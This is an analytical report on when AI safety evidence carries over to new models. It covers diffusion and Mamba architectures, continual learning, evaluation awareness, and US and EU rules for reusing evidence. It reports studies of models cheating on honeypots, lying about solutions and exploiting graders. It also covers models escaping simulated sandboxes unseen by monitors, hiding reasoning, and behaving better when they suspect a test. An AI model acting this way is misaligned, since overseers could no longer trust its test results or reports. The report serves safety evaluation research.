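Dream's greater resistance may be related to its history. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that Dream, which was built from the ordinary model Qwen2.5, kept much of Qwen's internal organisation after diffusion training. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, was organised differently. When the researchers skipped six of LLaDA's layers, it kept 94 per cent of its score on school mathematics, while Qwen's score fell to 42 per cent of normal after they skipped only four. Dream and LLaDA differ in other ways too, so this doesn't explain the results in the table, but it does suggest that evaluators should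 ask where a model's weights came from as well as what kind of model it is.

Steering methods and sparse autoencoders both had to be adapted for diffusion models. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) found that methods borrowed from ordinary models damage the text because they push the model in the same direction at every step. In one small model, the text's topic was half formed 2 per cent of the way through the process, but its sentiment was not half formed until 23 per cent. Concentrating the push on the steps where a trait was forming gave a better balance between control and quality. For *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to choose whether to train sparse autoencoders on the blank positions or the filled ones. The resulting features were interpretable, and steering with them often worked better than it did on comparable ordinary models.

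Zhou and colleagues also made the closest thing to a direct comparison between architecture and training. The features of two models with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives had an average similarity of only 0.08. Two pairs of models with related objectives but different architectures scored 0.15 and 0.23, even though one model in each pair was more than 50 times as large as the other. All of these figures are low and they come from only four models, but they are some evidence that the training objective matters more than the architecture. A method can also transfer to a new architecture when its findings do not. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that refusal in diffusion models lies roughly along one internal direction, as in ordinary models, but that direction did not work reliably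 in an ordinary model.

### Which methods depend on the architecture

Behavioural tests carry over most easily because they need only a system's inputs and outputs. A developer can give a Mamba model the same coding tasks and opportunities to cheat as a transformer, and grade the results with the same software. The same is true of systems much less like today's language models, such as one that learned to act before it learned much about the world. Many experiments with model organisms should also be repeatable. For example, the hackable tasks that Anthropic used to study reward hacking would work on any trainable system that can write code.

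There are also fairly general reasons to expect sparse decomposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, to be useful on unfamiliar systems. A system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, and people can follow a few active parts more easily than thousands. *WriteSAE* shows the idea still working after a change that broke the existing tool.

Researchers have also begun to translate models' activations into English. This might work on a new kind of system if systems trained on the same world come to represent it in similar ways. The low similarities between diffusion models weaken the case for the strongest version of this idea. A translator could still learn to convert between very different representations, but a developer would have to train and check it on the new system.

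To train honesty, a developer might ask a model after each task whether it broke any rules and reward a truthful confession. The developer could do this with any system that answers questions and learns from rewards, as long as the developer sometimes knows the true answer. Methods that read the chain of thought depend most on architecture, since they need a system that reasons in readable text. They should still work on Mamba. For diffusion models, they need a record of the order in which the model wrote the text. They fail on systems that reason at length in hidden numbers.

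Even if an old test runs on a new system, its result may not mean the same thing, because the new system may generalise differently. A questionnaire that identifies sycophantic transformers might not predict how another kind of system treats people. In a new system, a fault that researchers train into a model organism might also resemble naturally occurring faults less closely than it does in a transformer. The results for LLaDA are a small example. A test that put the phrase of agreement only at the start of the answer would run, but it would miss a weakness that LLaDA has and ordinary models do not.

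### Why tests of fixed weights go out of date

After training a model, a developer freezes its weights, so evaluators test the same model that people go on to use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests and then works for six months. It learns about software attacks from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it gradually refuses less. The original test results no longer describe the model in use, even though nobody attacked it.

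The transfer calculation from the start of this report gives a sense of how this differs from a new architecture. When a developer changes the architecture, the evaluator estimates once how likely the old evidence is to carry over (*t*), then tests the new model. If the model keeps learning, *t* keeps falling. Suppose that each weekly update leaves a 98 per cent chance that the evidence still applies, and that the probability of alignment is 0.95 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. After *n* weeks,

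P(aligned) = 0.98ⁿ × 0.95 + (1 − 0.98ⁿ) × 0.5

This gives 0.77 after 26 weeks and 0.66 after a year. The chance that the evidence still applies halves in about 34 weeks. These numbers are invented. A developer could raise *t* again by repeating the tests, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns from everything it does would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

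The paper suggests monitoring the network's internals instead. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, for instance, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the behaviour changed. The paper says the tools for this do not exist yet, and the experiments on new architectures suggest why it will be difficult. One encouraging result comes from *DLM-Scope*, in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base diffusion model remained useful after instruction training. However, when Young retrained his tool from a different random starting point, fewer than 1 per cent of the individual features came out the same. A developer who rebuilt the tool after each update could therefore lose track of the features being monitored. The mechanism that produces refusals may also change. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared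 three ways of training transformers to refuse harmful requests and found that the training method changed how the network computed a refusal.

Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that it stays safe. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system becomes less safe as the world around it changes, unless people update it. But with a frozen model, an evaluator can at least repeat an old test and know that any difference in the results comes from the model's surroundings.

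### What developers deployed in 2026

Continual learning can happen without changes to the weights. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, uses the term for any lasting update during deployment, including updates to stored memories, the scaffold or the agent's tools. Developers had already deployed weak forms of it, such as coding agents that save lessons for later sessions in text files like CLAUDE.md. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that these written memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them.

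Weight updates during use were much less common, at least in the first half of the year. The Oxford essay said in January that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. In June, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) described current language models as largely static, because a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) said in July that the field mostly treated continual learning as a problem of managing context. Forecasts differed widely. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was a major bottleneck.

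A developer can also continue training in separate stages. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers further trained an already capable chat model, partly for legal work. They say that evaluation has to establish what changed from the starting point, and they include safety among the things they test. Each version needs to be compared with the original as well as with the previous version, because small changes can add up. Suppose that a model complies with 1 per cent of some kind of harmful request and that each weekly update multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.1. The first weekly comparison would show a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, which would look like noise, but the rate would reach 11 per cent after 26 weeks and 59 per cent after a year.

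### Memories that people can read

The safety of continual learning depends heavily on where the learning is stored. A developer can find and delete a harmful entry in a memory file, but nobody knows how to reliably remove the same lesson once an update has spread it across billions of weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series, therefore considers updates much more dangerous when people cannot read them and when nothing limits how far the model can move from the version that evaluators tested. In the worst case, a model could read and write a memory of raw activations without producing any text, which would give it unlimited hidden serial depth even if the network were an ordinary transformer.

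Readable memory still makes a test run before release less reliable. After several months, an agent may have a long record of projects, mistakes and agreements, and an evaluator would struggle to invent one whose events are causally connected in the same way. The same memory can also affect two models differently. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 tended to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they had nothing to do with the conversation, while Claude ignored an irrelevant note. An evaluator therefore has to test the model together with its memories.

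*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways a model's goals might change after release. During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct, but it has little control over what the model encounters after release. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded for similar results might change in the same way. An agent that reflects on conflicts between its goals might also settle on a simpler principle that covers them all, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, and store that conclusion. If many copies share a memory, as they did in a crude way through the message board in the Hugging Face attack, one copy's conclusions can reach the others.

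The post doesn't claim that these possible routes are likely in every system. It also lists some expected benefits. A monitor could read an agent's memory as well as its reasoning, a developer could correct a new kind of mistake soon after it appeared, and an agent that remembered its past actions could report on them more accurately.

### Byrnes on imitators that keep learning

Byrnes thinks readable notes will not be enough for learning that matters. In the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the book, because each concept depends on earlier ones and a single pass through the network has a limited number of layers in which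 to build them up. The weights do not change between passes, so the textbook and any notes the model has written are just as unfamiliar on the next pass. A human student can make progress because studying changes the student's brain.

A commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers could absorb quickly. Reinforcement learning could reward it for finding explanations that worked. The commenter admitted that this might be messy and inefficient, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra. The disagreement matters for alignment evidence because, if the commenter is right, much of a capable system's new knowledge could stay in text that people can inspect.

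If Byrnes is right, some procedure has to keep changing the weights, and the new learning comes from that procedure instead of from imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe therefore does not cover an imitator with such a procedure added. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player that learned by copying people who were kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it goes on learning from its score.

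The main reply is that the procedure could include character training, which teaches a model to behave according to a described set of values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a little of it every day before returning the model to work. People also tend to interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, and a model might do the same. Byrnes doubts that this would last. He argues that character training works because promises to be honest are usually followed by honest behaviour in human writing, and that this connection may weaken as the weights move away from pretraining. A fixed judge could be a separate check, but strong training against it would teach the model to fool it, and weak training might not stop the drift.

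*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that continual learning could accidentally undo safety training, but it does not measure this risk. The better-aligned models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments stayed aligned fairly well under further training, so it is reasonable to expect good character training to survive some further learning. But in both cases the developer chose the training and decided when to stop, whereas CodeBot would keep learning from whatever its users gave it. A test closer to CodeBot's situation would let a model update its weights for months on realistic work, with and without daily character training, and compare each version with the original.

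### Where the criterion strains

The comparison mostly supports considering how a change affects incentives, agency and legibility before considering how original it is. A Mamba model with the same rewards and the same job as a transformer should still have to write out long reasoning, and most of the tools researchers tried on Mamba worked with modest changes. The developer's test results also apply to the model that people use. A transformer that learns from its users has a familiar design, but after testing it gets new incentives that the developer did not choose.

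*WriteSAE* is a difficult case for this view because a change in the shape of the memory was enough to make a standard tool unusable. It seems right to reply that legibility includes a network's internal workings as well as its written reasoning. But then almost any new architecture would alter legibility to some degree, and engineering novelty would become a useful warning sign for interpretability evidence in particular. Nguyen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Their three models were all transformers, yet architectural differences affected how reliably the researchers could steer refusals, separately from the effect of the training method.

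Continual learning sometimes applies an old idea in a new place and sometimes requires new research. Keeping notes in a text file takes almost no research, but constantly updating the weights without losing earlier skills would be a considerable advance. An evaluator who watched only for new ideas would probably notice the weight updates and overlook the notes, even though months of notes can also make an old test unrepresentative.

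A harder problem is that the three properties describe a system at one time. A model could keep learning with the same kind of reward, the same degree of agency and equally readable reasoning, and still become very different from the version that passed its tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model. If a model keeps learning, an evaluator therefore also has to ask how much it has changed since the evidence was collected, even if no one has deliberately altered its rewards, job or design.

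## Models that recognise tests, and the objection from capability

Alignment evidence can also go out of date when a developer keeps the same training methods, gives the new model the same job and freezes its weights. The new model may just be more capable, and more capable models are often better at recognising that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This is the hardest case for a criterion based on incentives, agency and legibility, because a behavioural test can stop working even when none of the three has changed.

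### How suspicion distorts a measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 per cent of the time when it does not. If *q* is the share of cases in which it suspects one, then

observed rate = *q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 20%

If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials, the measured rate is about 2.7 per cent. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of real uses, the true rate is about 18 per cent, nearly seven times as high. More trials would only make the 2.7 per cent estimate more precise.

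Test recognition also distorts comparisons between models. If an earlier model had the same two rates but suspected a test in only 30 per cent of trials, it would have scored 14.6 per cent. The developer would see measured misbehaviour fall by more than four-fifths from one model to the next, even if both treated their users equally badly.

An evaluator who knew which trials had aroused suspicion could report the others separately. In 1,000 trials, the 40 without suspicion would include about 8 cases of misbehaviour. That gives the right rate, 20 per cent, but with so few trials the evaluator could only place the true rate between about 10 and 35 per cent. The evaluator would also have to detect the suspicion. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a Claude Mythos model has acted on awareness of a test without any trace of it in its written reasoning. An evaluator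 relying on that reasoning would wrongly count the trial as one without suspicion.

The distortion comes entirely from the difference between the two rates. If a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicions would not distort the measurement, however common they were.

### The UK institute's December findings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways that oversight might degrade. The institute has since tracked the problem in its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reported that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

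In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure comes from a single test, and we can't treat it as the share of runs in which awareness changed the result, because a model can raise the possibility and dismiss it, or believe it and carry on as before.

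The institute also measured abilities that could help a model avoid oversight. It now estimates that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for the models it had tested before. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

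In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not name, escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

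These tests ran with Mythos 5.2's safeguards switched off, so the results are better evidence of what the model could do than of what it would do in a product. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on a recent model, though also one of the least polished. It used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs, the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This sentence cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut Fable 5.1's share only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 and Mythos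 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the prompt change that had been most revealing in earlier experiments. The real effect of suspicion could be larger than 27 percentage points, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected the honeypot even without any mention of a benchmark.

Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them and sometimes lied about its solutions. Its general tendency to lie, overclaim and take advantage of weak graders seemed similar to Opus 5.5's. A developer relying on the honeypots alone would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than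 Opus 5.5.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found an error in the other direction. It studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models compared made good decisions less often in safety tests than in similar situations in production.

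Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their scores, but telling them the evaluation's purpose made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved scores in opposite directions. The gap between tests and production was widest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. A model might, for example, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have respected in production. If we swap the two rates in the earlier example, so that the model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it suspects a test, the measured rate is 19.3 per cent and the true rate is 3.8 per cent.

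These experiments seem to disagree about whether it matters if a model knows it is being tested, but peralice's sentence both announced a test and revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to giving away the objective. A model's beliefs about what the evaluators want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises a test. If so, evaluators can't correct for awareness just by counting how often a model mentions tests, because two models with the same count may have different beliefs about how to pass.

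Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic identified features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one for fake or suspicious content, that had grown stronger over training. Suppressing such features reduced how often the model said it was in a test from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, and raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to between 1 and 9 per cent. The suppression may also have disrupted other things, so the model's reduced suspicion may not explain the whole rise. Leike says that agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5, but some of that improvement may have depended on the model recognising the tests.

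Anthropic now looks for awareness that affects a decision. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of the changes in the model's choices. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43 per cent figure can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

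When a model may have recognised a test, its bad behaviour is more reliable evidence than its good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 used the same reasoning to excuse attacks on real people in July. Misbehaviour in a test shows that a mistaken belief about the situation can lead a model to do harm, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the test may overstate how often this will happen in real use.

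### What OpenAI's methods can and cannot show

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that try to expose failures. It discusses evaluation awareness as a problem for the external validity of the fixed tests (how far their results hold outside the test). The other methods have different weaknesses. Monitoring a released model covers real behaviour, but only what the monitor can detect, and only after people have started to rely on the model. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved or the auditors may have missed something.

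OpenAI also uses deployment simulation to try to measure a model's real behaviour before release. The new model continues the opening parts of real conversations from an earlier deployment, and graders look for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knows about. The model has little reason to suspect a test, because the conversation was not written as one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models suspected an evaluation about as often in the simulation as in production, which was not true of traditional tests.

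Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a simulation to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur in use, and registered the predictions. The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to other releases. In 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was. It was also more accurate than tests built from challenging prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare the two. These samples are small, but few alignment tests have been checked against later behaviour.

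The method provides little evidence about rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million, replaying 100,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing it even once. The conversations also reflect what people asked an earlier model to do. If the new model is capable enough that users give it much longer tasks, the old conversations will not contain those tasks, so even a realistic replay may miss the situations in which the new model misbehaves.

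### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a broader version of the objection from capability. He argued that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. False beliefs lead to failures in every field, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down, and those failures correct the beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. Soares therefore expected a "sharp left turn", after which evidence from weaker systems would no longer be reliable, regardless of how those systems had been trained.

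A common analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented contraception. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the debate in 2025, draws a narrower lesson. People have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes attributes this to a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense and accumulating the results without limit.

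Byrnes thought at the time that public AI models barely had this cycle, because they did not permanently revise what they knew. He defines the sharp left turn as the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning. He thought it could come suddenly or over a couple of years, and that making models larger would not be enough to produce it.

Optimists reply that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, since an AI that is robustly motivated to be obedient will keep that motivation in new situations. Byrnes asks whether the motivation would stay robust as the AI repeatedly revised its ideas, its options and the concepts it used to think about them. Another reply is that developers can do more than the evolutionary analogy implies. Evolution could use only crude drives such as hunger, whereas developers can describe the conduct they want in detail to a model that already understands the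 description. Goals expressed in concepts should also generalise better than goals tied to simple sensations.

These are good reasons to doubt the analogy as a prediction about present models, but weaker reasons to doubt it for a system that keeps revising the concepts in which its goals are expressed. Byrnes also argues that the behaviour of present models can't settle the matter, because the transition has not happened. That leaves the transfer probability *t* uncertain for the later system, but gives no reason to set it at zero.

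Byrnes's version is also easier to act on than Soares's because he identifies a change in how a system learns. An evaluator can look for early forms of that change in the notes an agent keeps, the memories it shares with other agents and any updates to its weights. An evaluator who already treats continual learning as a reason to retest would be prepared. If Soares is right that general ability alone can outpace alignment, there may be no change in the training setup to look for.

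### Wentworth and Greenblatt on paradigm shifts

Some of the disagreement about current alignment research comes from different expectations about how AI will progress. The alignment researcher John Wentworth says that paradigm shifts will invalidate current work. Ryan Greenblatt says that progress is more continuous, which would give methods developed on one generation of models a better chance of working on the next.

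The changes examined so far don't fully support either inference. Mamba differs substantially from the transformer, yet researchers tried interpretability tools on it and got most of them to work. Fable 5.2 was an ordinary successor to Fable 5.1, but the two models reacted very differently to the same sentence. Wentworth may be right that major changes are coming but wrong that they will void most present findings. Greenblatt may be right about the pace even if some findings go out of date within months.

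Even when progress is gradual, old evidence becomes less reliable over time. If a finding has a 90 per cent chance of carrying over from each model to the next, and the chances are independent, it has a 59 per cent chance of holding after five models and a 35 per cent chance after ten. The advantage of gradual progress is that researchers can test each model before the next one arrives. Greenblatt does not expect present methods to work forever, and says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

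### Leike's argument from repeated correction

Jan Leike's reply to the objection from capability relies on this opportunity to test each model. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. Evidence from today's model then has to be good enough for the next model, not for a superintelligence, because the next model will provide new evidence.

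Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He thinks a new model will not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training one takes so much capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. Hubinger adds that model organisms let researchers practise before anything depends on the result.

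Anthropic's response to the blackmail results gives this some support, since changing the training data improved later models even on tests unlike that data. If evidence from weak systems were always unreliable, it would be hard to explain why the corrections carried over as far as they did.

But developers can correct a failure only if they find it, and evaluation awareness makes that harder. In the earlier example, a developer who measured misbehaviour at 2.7 per cent would have little reason to suspect that the true rate was 18 per cent. Repeated correction could even make the problem worse if a developer keeps whichever training changes improve the score and some of those changes work by making the model better at recognising tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some of the alignment training done on OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness.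 Real use may still reveal failures, but later, and perhaps after they have hurt someone.

The developer must also keep enough control after its mistakes to fix them. Leike acknowledges that alignment researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Transformer also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects problems to be particularly likely as AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do.

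Anthropic relies on a form of Leike's argument when it assesses its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with prior models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Either would weaken the inference from earlier models, and the second could also hide that weakening.

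### Whether capability belongs on the list

Capability does have much of its effect through incentives, agency and legibility. Pachocki and colleagues found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and this reduces legibility. People give more capable agents longer tasks and more freedom. A model can also learn new behaviour from an unchanged reward once it is capable enough to find a loophole.

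Training incentives also explain part of evaluation awareness. The talk on o3 describes an experimental model whose rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement learning run. An evaluator who asked what the run rewarded would have had good reason to check whether the model was learning to think about its graders.

Incentives don't seem to explain all of it. Longterm Wiki describes a study of 15 open-weight models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, in which evaluation awareness rose with model size according to a power law. OpenAI also observes that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable. Mowshowitz saw no meaningful difference between the training summary in Mythos 5.2's system card and the earlier ones. A summary can omit a great deal, so Anthropic may have trained the model differently,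 but someone relying on the summary would have found no warning.

A model could also have the same rewards and the same job as its predecessor, write in plain English that it thinks it is in a test, and behave better as a result. The test would then underestimate how often the model misbehaves, even though its reasoning is legible. Legible reasoning would help the evaluator notice the problem, but it would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The three properties therefore leave something out, and capability should be a fourth.

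An evaluator should ask whether the new model can do something that a particular piece of evidence relied on it being unable or unwilling to do. General capability would be too broad a criterion, because nearly every new model has more of it. A honeypot works only if the model treats it like ordinary work, and a monitor that reads only actions works only if the model can't escape by steps that look harmless. Developers can measure whether each condition holds. When Fable 5.1 learned that it was in a benchmark, its cheating rate fell by 4 points, so recognising the test would not have changed its score much. Fable 5.2's rate fell by 27 points, which a developer could have discovered only by repeating the comparison on the new model.

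## Rules on when safety evidence can be reused

Repeating every test on every new model would avoid reliance on stale evidence, but it would be slow and expensive, and much of the repetition would reveal nothing new. Regulators and companies therefore have to decide when evidence from an older model can count towards a newer one. Any rule they adopt treats some differences between the models as relevant and ignores the rest. Medical regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did.

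### Substantial equivalence in US device law

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medical device of moderate risk usually doesn't have to prove from scratch that the device is safe. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can instead show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA works through the comparison in order:

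1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, they are not equivalent.
5. If the questions are the same, does the company have acceptable methods for answering them, and do its data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

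The statute allows different technology as long as it does "not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than the predicate device". Suppose a company makes a catheter from a new plastic. Whether the plastic irritates tissue was already a question for the old catheter, so the company can answer it with new data. If the company instead coats the old catheter with a drug, someone has to ask how much of the drug reaches the blood, a question that didn't apply to the uncoated catheter. The new plastic might be a considerable scientific advance and the drug might be decades old, but only the drug raises a different safety question. This is close to the distinction between engineering novelty and safety-relevant novelty.

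The best-known criticism is that small changes accumulate. Each device can serve as the predicate for the next, so the last one in a long chain may have little in common with the first. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the claims of equivalence behind a metal-on-metal hip implant that its maker had recalled in 2010. The claims went back more than five decades, through 95 devices. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee had already recommended replacing the process, partly because nobody had systematically assessed many of the original predicates. The law excludes only devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated, so a device recalled by its manufacturer can still serve as a predicate.

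In 2022 Congress added an option that suits software better. A company can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could work for an AI model that keeps learning after release, provided the developer can specify in advance how far the model may change and how to measure that change.

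### The EU's test for similar models

The European Union has a comparable rule for AI. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Developers can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the law, although following it is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

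Under the Code, a developer assesses "systemic risks", which include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For each risk, it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A full assessment must have found the reference model's risks acceptable, or the model must have been on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

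The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to materialise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

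A developer that meets these conditions can skip some obligations, such as giving independent evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. But the ban on higher scores means the provision mostly helps smaller or cheaper models, and a company can't use it to apply existing evidence to a much more capable one.

The *Code of Practice* also seems to prevent the long chains that critics found in device law. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped part of it by relying on a comparison should not qualify. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. The exception for models released before July 2025 weakens this protection, because it lets a company compare a new model with one that never went through the full process. Device law has the same weakness, since devices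 sold before the current system began in 1976 can serve as predicates.

### How the Code treats incentives, agency and legibility

Most changes will fall under a broader set of duties. Before releasing a model, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In effect, the developer writes down the transfer assumption in advance. For example, a developer that relied on monitoring a model's chain of thought could list a drop in the monitor's catch rate as one such condition.

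The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, a serious incident, and developments that weaken the external validity of earlier tests. If the developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

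The three properties all appear in these provisions, as does capability, though the rules for them differ in strength.

| Property | What the developer must report or compare | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The training method and data, and how they differ from those of its other models | The similarity test compares propensities, which a developer may not have measured well, instead of the rewards that shaped them |
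| Agency | The model's tools, its use and its place in larger systems | The similarity test's list of known differences omits tools and other "affordances", though they could count as other grounds for concern |
| Legibility | Information relevant to whether safety measures work, such as a less legible chain of thought | There is no minimum level of legibility |
| Capability | Benchmark scores and material changes in ability | Light-weight benchmarks may miss an ability that matters to one kind of evidence |

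The provision on external validity is especially useful for models that recognise tests. If a developer learned after release that a model had behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, the developer would have grounds to update the report even though the model had not changed.

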